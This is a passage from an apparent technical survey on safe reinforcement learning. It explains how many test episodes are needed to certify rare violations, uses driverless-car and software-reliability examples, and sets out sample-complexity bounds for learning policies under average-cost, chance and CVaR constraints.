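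Pandit and colleagues chose an average for a similar reason. In their view, a limit on every possible response would make training focus on the single worst violation and become brittle. Their method also uses a rectified penalty, but they apply it after averaging, as max(E[c] − d, 0), whereas RePO averages max(c, 0). Averaging first lets harmless responses offset harmful ones, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

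An average limit also remains usable when some risk is unavoidable. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their almost-sure criterion can be too restrictive for some applications. Shen and colleagues point out that if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no policy can maintain a given probability of safety indefinitely, so even a chance constraint has to cover a finite period. Suppose a forklift strays into the warehouse aisle once in a million deliveries and hits the robot. Both routes then fail the worst-case criterion, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The expected collision cost per delivery would be 0.001 in the aisle and 1 on the crossing, and a limit anywhere between those figures would still keep the robot off the crossing.

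## How many trials does it take to show that violations are rare?

The warehouse examples have so far treated the crossing's collision rate, one delivery in 1,000, as known. A real operator would have to estimate it by testing. In the simplest test, the policy stays fixed, the episodes are independent, and each one has the same unknown probability p of containing a violation. The tester runs n episodes and counts how many contain a violation.

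### A clean record

A policy with violation rate p gets through n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. When n is small, even a dangerous policy often has a clean record. The record becomes good evidence once a policy at the limit would rarely achieve it:

(1 − p)^n ≤ β.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − p)). For small p the denominator is almost exactly p, so

n ≈ ln(1/β) / p.

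The highest violation rate the tester will accept is p, the δ of a chance constraint. At 95 percent confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p episodes without a violation. A policy with a rate above p is even less likely to pass than one with a rate of exactly p.

| Highest acceptable rate | Clean trials, 90% confidence | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at one trial a minute |
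|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 5,700 years |

For small p, the number of trials needed grows linearly with 1/p, so reducing p by a factor of ten, as in going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent reliability, takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trials because the number depends on β only through its logarithm. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence takes about 50 percent more trials, whatever the value of p.

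Better analysis of the same pass-or-fail results cannot reduce the number of trials needed. A policy that fails in 1 percent of episodes has a 13 percent chance of completing 200 episodes without a failure, so a tester who accepts 200 clean episodes as proof of a 1 percent limit runs a 13 percent risk of error. Shorter tests require other information, such as knowledge of which situations are dangerous.

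The rule limits the chance of accepting a bad policy, but it can easily reject a good one. The crossing has a 74 percent chance of passing a 299-delivery test for a limit of 1 in 100. It has only a 5 percent chance of passing the 2,995-delivery test for a limit of 1 in 1,000, although its true violation rate equals that limit. A policy needs a true violation rate about 58 times lower than the limit to have a 95 percent chance of passing.

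Loose limits take few trials to check. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, used 200 yes-or-no judgments to select recorded robot runs for training, with 90 percent confidence that at most a quarter of the selected runs were over budget. Nine runs that all stayed within budget would be enough to show this, but their method needs more because it has to tolerate some bad runs and search for a cut-off. It produced a certificate on four of 15 tasks and none on the other 11. The certificate covers only the training data, not the behaviour of the policy trained on them.

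### Why an average can be easier to establish

An average can need far fewer episodes. If the total cost of an episode always lies between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average over n episodes is far from the true mean:

P(|average − E[C]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/R²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives n = R² ln(2/β) / (2ε²). If costs lie between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence requires 738 episodes. This number is the same whether violations occur in one episode in ten or one in a billion.

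The figure of 738 episodes is low because it allows an error of 0.05. If a violation costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the mean cost is the violation probability, and 738 episodes determine it only to within five percentage points. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million episodes, because the number of episodes grows with 1/ε². For a policy that never fails, 2,995 episodes are enough to show, by the clean-record rule, that the violation rate is at most 0.001.

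The number of trials needed depends as much on the range R as on the error. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested trained policies in Safety-Gymnasium by observing their actions but not their internal workings. One policy had an average cost of 29.3 over 10,000 episodes of a navigation task, and Hoeffding's inequality could show only that the true mean was below 44.3. That gap of 15 corresponds to a range of 1,000, and reducing it to 1 would take 2.25 million episodes. The bound on reward was useless, guaranteeing only that the true mean was above −278 when the measured average was 21.7. The same 10,000 episodes gave a tighter bound on the policy's failure rate, which was measured at 2.9 percent and shown to be below 3.3 percent.

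Averages lose their advantage when a harm is rare and enormous. Suppose an accident costs 1,000,000 and happens in one episode out of a million, so it adds 1 to the mean cost. A test of 100,000 episodes misses it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90 percent, and the accident then adds nothing to the measured average. If it occurs once, it adds 10, which is ten times its true contribution, so no test of this length can estimate that contribution accurately.

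Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.8 trillion episodes to estimate that mean to within 1. Counting accidents requires far fewer. To show that an accident of cost L adds at most m to the mean, the tester must show that its probability is at most m/L, which takes about 3L/m episodes without an accident. With L = 1,000,000 and m = 5, that is 600,000 episodes. A limit on average cost therefore takes few episodes to verify only when the largest possible cost is small compared with the error the operator can tolerate. If the largest cost is a death or a destroyed plant, verifying the average again requires showing that such accidents are rare.

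### When the test finds failures

Most policies fail sometimes, and the tester can then use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the violation rate at which k or fewer failures in n episodes would have probability β. The policy passes if this bound is no higher than the limit. With k = 0, the method reduces to the clean-record rule. GS and colleagues calculated how many episodes a tester needs to show with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 percent.

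| Failures seen | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The first failure adds 32 episodes to the test, but the main expense comes from a true rate close to the limit. If the limit is δ and the true rate is p, a policy has roughly an even chance of passing when

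n ≈ z² δ(1 − δ) / (δ − p)²,

where z is 1.28 for 90 percent confidence. Halving the distance to the limit quadruples the number of episodes. With a limit of 5 percent, a policy with a true rate of 4 percent needs about 900 episodes for an even chance of passing, one at 4.5 percent needs about 3,300, and one at 4.9 percent needs about 79,000. (These figures include a small correction for counting whole failures.)

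In one test by GS and colleagues, a simulated car failed in 4.6 percent of 10,000 episodes, either by missing the goal of the task or by exceeding a cost budget of 100. The upper bound on the failure rate was 5.1 percent, so the policy was rejected. A 90 percent bound for that test alone would have been about 4.9 percent, and the policy would have passed. But GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine combinations of sensor and motor noise and wanted 90 percent confidence in all nine results together, so they allowed each result a 1.1 percent chance of error instead of 10 percent. Without such a correction, a buyer who compares many policies or settings will eventually approve one that passed only by chance.

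Each number of episodes in the table assumes that the tester chose it in advance. GS and colleagues instead suggest starting small and adding episodes while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but it makes an unsafe policy more likely to pass if the tester still uses the table's thresholds. Suppose a tester passes a policy if it has no failures after 45 episodes, at most one after 77, or at most two after 105. A policy with a true failure rate just above 5 percent then passes about 18 percent of the time, not 10. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, avoid this with confidence intervals that remain valid whenever testing stops, though these are somewhat wider than intervals for a test of fixed length.

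### Long runs and large fleets

Risks add up over the steps of an episode as they do over repeated deliveries. If each step carries a small independent risk q, an episode of H steps contains a violation with probability about Hq. For a limit of 0.001 per episode and 1,000 steps, q can be at most about one in a million. Showing that takes 3 million steps without a violation, which is the same 3,000 episodes as before, so counting steps instead of episodes adds no evidence.

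A fleet also needs a lower collision rate per delivery than a single robot does. If 500 warehouse robots each make 200 deliveries a day over the crossing, a collision rate of one in 1,000 means about 100 collisions a day. Suppose the company wants at most a 1 percent chance of any collision in a year. The fleet makes 36.5 million deliveries a year, so the rate per delivery has to be below about one in 3.6 billion.

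The required test is easiest to calculate with a whole year of fleet operation as one trial. The limit is then 1 in 100, and the first row of the clean-record table gives 299 fleet-years without a collision. A single clean year proves very little about the next one, because at 95 percent confidence it is consistent with any collision risk up to 95 percent a year.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars illustrate this arithmetic well because road deaths are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far they would have to drive to demonstrate safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, the clean-record rule requires 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At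 the time of the report, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

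All three rows use 95 percent confidence. The last also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a true improvement of only 5 percent in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths or injuries. Only crash rates seemed possible to assess by statistical comparison with human drivers, and even that could take years. The first row gives only a few million miles for injuries, but this is a lower bound that assumes no failures.

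Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has nearly reached the smallest of their three figures for deaths. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. In September 2026, Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

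The evidence for the second comparison is strong even though the events are few, because a large improvement takes much less evidence to establish than a small one. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 at the human benchmark rate. At 95 percent confidence, three events in 271 million miles put the true rate below about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the benchmark of 0.21.

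Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths alone. It does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, so its 271 million miles were not necessarily free of deaths. One death would raise the distance needed to match the 2013 rate from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two would raise it to about 580 million. The 2013 rate is also a poor benchmark for this fleet because it counts people killed on all American roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes on surface streets and compares them with human driving in the same places.

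An independent study supports the results on common crashes. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers.

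The clean-record rule applies to one fixed policy, but Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give less statistical power, and points out that research on other vehicle safety systems does the same. The pooled miles are a reasonable measure of what the service has done so far, but they are weaker evidence about the latest version, since an update can introduce a new fault. If a new version had driven 10 million miles without a death, those miles alone would show only that its death rate was below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate in 2013. Any stronger claim assumes that the new version is about as safe as the earlier ones, and Waymo relies on separate checks before each release to support that assumption.

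### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with systems such as aircraft flight controls, where the target can be as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such a low rate. For that target, the clean-record rule requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

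Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which failures become rarer as engineers find and fix faults, but this too takes an impractical amount of testing when the target failure rate is so low. The other was redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If only one failure in 1,000 is shared, the joint rate is one in 100 million, a hundred times higher. Showing that shared failures are rarer than that takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. The same objection applies to a backup policy for a robot, particularly if both policies learned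 from the same data.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, then after n clean trials the probability that the next m are also clean is

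(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With m = n, this is almost exactly one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has about an even chance of getting through another. To be 99 percent sure of a clean year, an operator would need about 99 clean years first. The clean-record rule gives a higher figure, 299, because it uses the worst value of p that the data have not excluded, while this calculation averages over all the plausible values.

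A prior of this kind barely reduces the number of trials needed to bound p itself. After n trials without a violation, the probability that p is at most δ is 1 − (1 − δ)^(n+1). For a limit of 1 in 100 at 95 percent, the prior reduces the number of trials from 299 to 298.

A more optimistic prior can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but then most of the evidence comes from the prior. Suppose an engineer is already 95 percent sure before testing that the failure rate is below one in a million. In the simplest such prior, that belief is equivalent to about 3 million trials without a failure, and another 1,000 real ones barely change it. The conclusion is therefore only as good as the reasons for the original belief. Experience with similar systems, careful development and a physical understanding of the machine can all be good reasons. Littlewood and Strigini judged that such evidence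 could strengthen a claim based on testing, but not enough to reach the most extreme targets.

The conclusion can also depend on details of the prior that the test cannot check. Suppose an engineer gives a policy a 50 percent chance of being perfect (p = 0) and considers every failure rate equally plausible if it is not. After 1,000 clean trials, the probability that the policy is perfect rises to 99.9 percent. Now suppose instead that an imperfect policy would have a single defect that causes a failure once in a million runs. The same 1,000 trials then raise the probability only from 50 to 50.03 percent, because a policy with that defect would almost certainly have passed them too.

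### If deployment differs from the test

Every count in this section assumes that the situations the policy meets in use resemble those in the test and occur about as often. Ray and Thakkar define reliability as the probability of correct behaviour for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. In one of their examples, an aircraft's terrain warning sounds too late at one combination of altitude, descent rate and nearby terrain. A test can reveal the fault, but the warning's failure rate in use depends on how often aircraft in the fleet meet those conditions.

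A failure rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. In experiments by GS and colleagues, the navigation policy with a failure rate of 2.9 percent failed in 39 percent of episodes when they added a small amount of random noise to its sensor readings. With twice as much sensor noise and some noise in its actions, it failed in 68 percent. Most of these failures were episodes in which the robot did not reach its goal, but the share of episodes that exceeded the cost budget also rose, from 2.1 to 15 percent. Action noise alone made almost no difference. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting, so the 2.9 percent estimate was precise, but it did not predict the failure rate with sensor noise.

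An operator who knows how much conditions can change can adjust the bound to account for it. If no kind of episode is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the violation rate in deployment is at most w times the rate in the test. With w = 10, the 2,995 clean deliveries that supported a limit of 1 in 1,000 under test conditions support a weaker limit of 1 in 100 in deployment.

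The trials must also be independent, which is why GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a new random state before each episode. Real deliveries are less independent because they share a building, a season and a group of forklift drivers. If the only dangerous driver was on holiday during the week of the test, 3,000 deliveries without a violation are closer to one observation than to 3,000.

When violations are very rare, even a tiny mismatch between test and deployment can account for most of the true violation rate. Suppose one deployment episode in 1,000 is of a kind that never occurs in the test. The policy might fail in all of those episodes, so its violation rate in deployment could be 0.001 even after a billion test trials without a violation.

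## How much data does it take to learn a policy that meets an average or high-probability limit?

A test measures the safety of one finished policy, but a learner has to find a good policy among many candidates. In an environment with 1,000 states and four actions in each, there are 4^1000, or about 10^602, ways to assign an action to every state, which is too many to test one by one. Many learning algorithms instead use their data to estimate how the environment behaves, then calculate what would happen under any policy, so the same observations can help to judge all of them.

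### Learning from a simulator

The simplest setting for counting observations is a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a randomly drawn next state. The learner can query each state and action as often as it likes. The sample complexity is the number of queries it needs.

The number of samples needed depends on five quantities. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent must look, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. If the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, their discounted totals lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The accuracy ε is how much less total reward the learned policy may earn than the best policy that meets the limit. The safety margin ζ, also called the Slater constant, is the gap between the budget d and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve.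 If the budget is 20 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 10, ζ is 10.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied two versions of the expected-cost limit. Under relaxed feasibility, the learned policy may exceed the budget by up to ε on average. Under strict feasibility, its expected cost must be at most d. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the learner needs about

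- SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) queries for the relaxed version
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) queries for the strict version.

The first number is also the minimum for learning with no safety limit, so a limit with a little slack requires almost no extra data. The strict version needs 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as many queries. As in testing, the confidence level has little effect on the number of queries.

| Requirement, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 | Queries per state and action | Total for 1,000 states and 4 actions |
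|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Strict, ζ = 10 | 100 million | 400 billion |
| Strict, ζ = 1 | 10 billion | 40 trillion |

These figures are rough because they omit some factors, but their ratios show the effect of the margin. The product (1 − γ)ζ is the margin as a fraction of the largest possible total cost. A margin of 10 out of 100 multiplies the relaxed number by 100, and a margin of 1 out of 100 multiplies it by 10,000.

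Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem. They construct a baseline environment and SA variants, each of which differs from the baseline in one transition probability. That difference changes which policy is best, and a learner needs about the strict number of queries to detect it. This is a worst-case result, so a learner may need far fewer queries in an easier environment.

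### Why a small margin is expensive

Vaswani and colleagues explain the effect with a choice between two actions, which could be two delivery routes. Suppose the fast route earns 100 and costs 30, the slow route earns nothing and costs 10, and the budget is 20. The margin is 10. The best policy uses each route half the time, for an average cost of 20 and an average reward of 50.

If the learner overestimates the cost of the slow route by 1, it has to take that route 53 percent of the time to keep the estimated average at 20, and the reward falls to about 47. If the fast route costs 21 and the slow route 19 instead, the margin is only 1. The same error then makes the slow route appear to cost exactly 20, so the learner has to use it every time and loses all 50 units of reward.

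If the learner underestimates a policy's cost, the true cost can exceed the budget. The relaxed version tolerates a small excess, so the learner only needs to know costs to within about ε. Under the strict version, the learner must aim below the budget to allow for error, and each unit of unused budget reduces the reward by the Lagrange multiplier λ. This multiplier can be as high as about 1/((1 − γ)ζ), because in the worst case the agent gives up all its reward, up to 1/(1 − γ), to lower its cost by ζ. To lose no more than ε in reward, the learner then has to know costs to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ. The number of queries grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so the strict version needs more queries by a factor of about 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

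The algorithm has five steps:

1. Query the simulator equally often for every state and action, and use the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
2. Shift the budget. The relaxed version raises it by 3ε/8, so that estimation errors do not exclude the best policy. The strict version lowers it by an amount proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ.
3. For the current λ, find the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost in the estimated model. This is an ordinary problem without a limit.
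4. Raise λ if that policy exceeds the shifted budget and lower it if the policy is under budget, then return to step 3.
5. After many rounds, return a mixture of all the policies found, each with equal weight.

Only the first step uses data. The rest is computation, although a small margin also increases the number of rounds.

The proof has to account for selection bias, because an optimiser favours policies whose costs are underestimated in the data. An error bound for a policy fixed in advance therefore does not apply to the policy it selects. Vaswani and colleagues add small random amounts to the rewards and restrict λ to a finite grid. With high probability, each value of λ then has one clearly best action in every state, so they can bound the error for all the resulting policies together. An earlier model-based method by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues needed a number of samples that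 grew with S² rather than S. In an environment with 1,000 states, S² is 1,000 times larger than S.

The strict algorithm takes ζ as an input, which the designer may not know. Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner can estimate ζ to within a factor of two with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra queries, which never exceeds the strict bound. If ζ is zero, as it always is when the budget is zero, the strict bound is infinite.

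### "Zero violation" on average

Vaswani and colleagues describe strict feasibility as "zero constraint violation", but the constraint is still on the expected cost. The warehouse crossing is therefore strictly feasible under a budget of 5, despite its occasional collisions.

The two-route example is worse because, if the routes cost exactly 30 and 10 on every trip, the best strictly feasible policy exceeds its budget of 20 on half of all trips. The mixture in step 5 has the same weakness, since some of its policies may exceed the budget as long as the others compensate.

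Assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to everything else turns a chance constraint into an average limit, apart from the effect of discounting. The budget is then δ, and the margin can be at most δ. With δ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the strict bound is at least 10^16 queries per state and action. This is far too high because the bound allows for total costs of up to 100, while the total here never exceeds 1. Chance constraints need a separate analysis to get a useful bound.

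### Learning without a simulator

Most robots can't jump to an arbitrary state. In online learning, the agent starts each episode from the beginning and sees only the states its own actions lead to. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that this restriction need not make the problem harder in the worst case. For episodes of H steps, its algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed version and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one. The strict version therefore needs about H²/ζ² times as many episodes, the same ratio as before with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

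The strict number matches the lower bound for learning with a simulator. That bound also applies to online learning. A simulator can generate whole episodes, so an online algorithm that beat the bound could run on the simulator and beat it there too.

These are still very large numbers for physical machines. With 1,000 states, four actions, 100 steps per delivery and ε = 1, the relaxed version needs about 4 billion deliveries. A fleet of 500 robots that each make 200 deliveries a day would need about 110 years to make that many. The strict version with ζ = 10 would take the same fleet 11,000 years.

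To encourage exploration, the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts a bonus from their estimated cost. This makes it treat those actions as safer than estimated. The feasibility guarantee applies only to the final mixture, so the agent may exceed the budget while learning.

Some systems run indefinitely, with no episodes and no reason to discount the future. For these systems, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) limits the long-run average cost per step. Two quantities replace the horizon. The transient time B bounds the average time the system takes to settle into the states it will keep returning to. The span, written W here, bounds how much the starting state can affect the total reward or cost relative to the long-run average.

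| Setting | Average may exceed the limit by ε | Average must meet the limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with simulator (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | queries |
| Episodes of H steps, online (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | episodes |
| Long-run average, with simulator (Wei and colleagues) | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²) | queries |

In the long-run setting, costs and margins are per step and lie between 0 and 1, so the strict version needs 1/ζ² times as many queries, apart from the omitted factors. A margin of 0.1 multiplies the number by 100 and a margin of 0.01 by 10,000, just as margins of 10 and 1 did when the largest total was 100. Wei and colleagues' upper bounds assume a condition on how much the results of each policy vary. The part of their lower bound that involves B applies only to algorithms that sample every state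 and action equally often.

The guarantee limits only the average cost, so an individual robot can still exceed the limit. The learned policy is a mixture that picks one rule at random at the start and follows it forever. A robot that picks a rule with a cost above the limit will stay above it for its whole working life, even though the mixture as a whole is strictly feasible.

Meeting several limits at once requires more data. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives upper bounds in which m limits multiply the number of samples by m in the relaxed version and by m³ in the strict version. Five limits therefore multiply the bounds by 5 and 125, though the true increase may be smaller. In the relaxed version, the bound for the older method of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues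 grows only logarithmically with the number of limits, but it has a worse factor of S².

All these formulas assume a table with a separate entry for every state, which is impossible for camera images or text. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the distinction between relaxed and strict feasibility to environments whose behaviour is a linear function of known features. Large neural networks do not satisfy this linearity assumption either.

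### Limiting the probability of a violation

A chance constraint is harder to handle than an average limit, but Lu and Yi prove that, under certain assumptions, it need not require much more data. They compare the learned policy's reward with that of the best policy whose violation probability is at most δ − ρ, where ρ is a safety margin measured in probability. To come within ε of that reward, the learner needs about

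SA × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

queries. The first term is the familiar number for learning without a limit, and the second is the price of certifying safety. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the first term is a million queries per state and action. The second is 10,000 for ρ = 0.1, a million for ρ = 0.01 and 100 million for ρ = 0.001. Down to a margin of one percentage point, the chance constraint therefore at most doubles the total.

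The method uses what Lu and Yi call a Bellman distributional certificate. It includes the remaining budget z in the state, as Sauté RL does, and calculates the probability q of running out of budget by working backwards from the end of the episode:

q(s, z, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × q(s′, z − γ^t c, t + 1).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, a is the action the policy takes, and c is its cost. At the end, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise.

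Suppose a robot has two steps left and a remaining budget of 1, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of a scrape that costs 1. It exceeds the budget only if it scrapes twice. The recursion gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. (Discounting is ignored here.)

The learner has to estimate the 10 percent chance of a scrape from data. For each state and action, it keeps the set of all transition probabilities consistent with the data, and it uses the worst member of that set at every step of the recursion. If the data allow a scrape rate of up to 20 percent, the calculated violation probability is 4 percent instead of 1. The learner also rounds costs up and the budget down to keep the calculation cautious. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose calculated violation probability is at most δ − 3ρ/4. If no policy passes, it returns "unresolved".

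One set of plausible probabilities for each state and action covers every budget, step and policy, including a policy chosen after looking at the data, so the amount of data needed does not grow with the number of policies. With n queries per state and action, the estimated distribution of whole runs differs from the true one by about √(H/n), where H is about 1/(1 − γ). A violation probability is off by at most that much, so an error of ρ requires n to be about H/ρ². A total reward can be off by H times as much, because it ranges up to H, so an error of ε requires n to be about H³/ε². These two requirements give the two terms in the bound.

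### How far the comparison with averages goes

The second term looks much smaller than the strict bound for expected costs, but Lu and Yi warn that the safety terms are not directly comparable because the margins differ. The benchmarks also differ. Vaswani and colleagues compare the learned policy with the best one that meets the limit, including policies that reach the limit exactly, while Lu and Yi compare it only with policies that leave a margin of ρ.

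By a rough calculation, limiting a probability takes about as much data as limiting an average with the same relative margin. Suppose a learner with an average limit also had to compete only with policies that leave a fraction f of the largest possible cost unused. It would need to estimate costs to within about f/(1 − γ). The error bound of Vaswani and colleagues then implies about SA/((1 − γ)f²) queries for safety, which is Lu and Yi's second term with f in place of ρ.

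The result depends on strong assumptions. Each action may lead to only a few possible next states, and the learner must know an upper bound on how many. A robot that moves between a handful of neighbouring squares satisfies this, but one whose position changes by a continuous random amount does not. The theorem also assumes a planning oracle, a procedure that finds the best certified policy once the data are collected. Lu and Yi show that exact planning is NP-hard even when the environment is fully known and has no randomness, because it includes the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. Rewards correspond to the values and costs to the weights. A chance constraint can therefore require little data but more computation than is practical.

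The theorem covers only deterministic policies, so Lu and Yi's benchmark can fall short of the coin-tossing policies that Shen and colleagues studied.

Lu and Yi tested the algorithm on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the aim was to keep the probability of excessive line overloads below 15 percent. With 5,000 samples per state and action, it found the best policy in its class in all 60 trials. They also tried substituting a limit on expected cost, set low enough for Markov's inequality to guarantee the same 15 percent. That version returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Even with a million, its reward was about 0.2 percent lower, because the substitute limit excludes policies that satisfy the chance constraint. Much of the difference in data comes from how strict the substitute limit was, so the test doesn't show that chance constraints generally need less data.

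Lu and Yi also present a method that learns directly from whole runs without a planning oracle. It tests its final policy on fresh runs, which removes the selection bias, so any policy that passes is safe at the stated confidence. But the method can get stuck on a mediocre policy, and the final policy may fail the test.

### The price of a very small δ

A violation probability cannot be negative, so the margin ρ cannot exceed the limit δ. If the limit is one violation in 1,000 runs, ρ is at most 0.001, and the safety term in Lu and Yi's upper bound is at least 100 million queries per state and action at γ = 0.99. If ρ stays a fixed share of δ, each tenfold cut in δ multiplies that term by 100.

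Their lower bound does not prove that this increase is unavoidable. In the problems they use for the proof, even the safest policy violates the budget in 22 or 23 percent of runs, and the limit δ is that figure plus ρ. The theorem therefore establishes the 1/ρ² growth for limits a little over 20 percent, but does not show whether it also holds at 0.1 percent.

A smaller increase is plausible because the number of violations varies less from one sample to the next when violations are rare. Telling a rate of δ from a rate of δ − ρ then takes only about δ/ρ² runs. If the failures in Lu and Yi's hard problems were made rarer, the same style of argument would suggest a minimum of about SAδ/((1 − γ)ρ²) queries. When ρ is half of δ, this minimum grows as 1/δ, like the number of trials in a clean record. This is an extrapolation from their proof, and they do not state or prove it.

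The final test in their second method illustrates the gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality and needs 2 ln(2/β)/ρ² fresh runs for a single constraint. For δ = 0.001 and 95 percent confidence, that is at least 7.4 million runs, whereas 2,995 runs without a violation would be enough to demonstrate the same limit. A method that exploited the rarity of violations might reduce the number of runs needed for learning by a similar factor. For now, cutting both δ and the margin tenfold multiplies the safety term by 100 in the proven upper bound, and probably by at least ten in any method.

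### Learning to improve the worst episodes

The data needed to optimise CVaR depends on rarity in a similar way. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) studies an agent that maximises the average reward of its worst fraction α of episodes. The agent's regret is its total shortfall from the best possible CVaR over K episodes of learning. With total rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, Wang, Kallus and Sun prove that on some problems every algorithm has regret of at least about √(SAK/α).

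Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per episode. To bring it down to ε, the agent needs about

K = SA/(αε²)

episodes. At α = 0.01, this is 100 times as many as for the ordinary average, where α = 1.

The proof compares two actions that either succeed, with a reward of 1, or fail, with a reward of 0. With α = 0.01, an action that succeeds 99 percent of the time has a CVaR of 0, because its worst 1 percent of episodes are all failures. An action that succeeds 99.1 percent of the time has a CVaR of 0.1, because a tenth of its worst 1 percent are successes. A difference of 0.001 in the success rate therefore produces a difference of 0.1 in CVaR. To tell which action is better, the agent has to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.9 percent, which takes on the order of 10,000 trials, compared with on the order of 100 for two ordinary averages that differ by 0.1.

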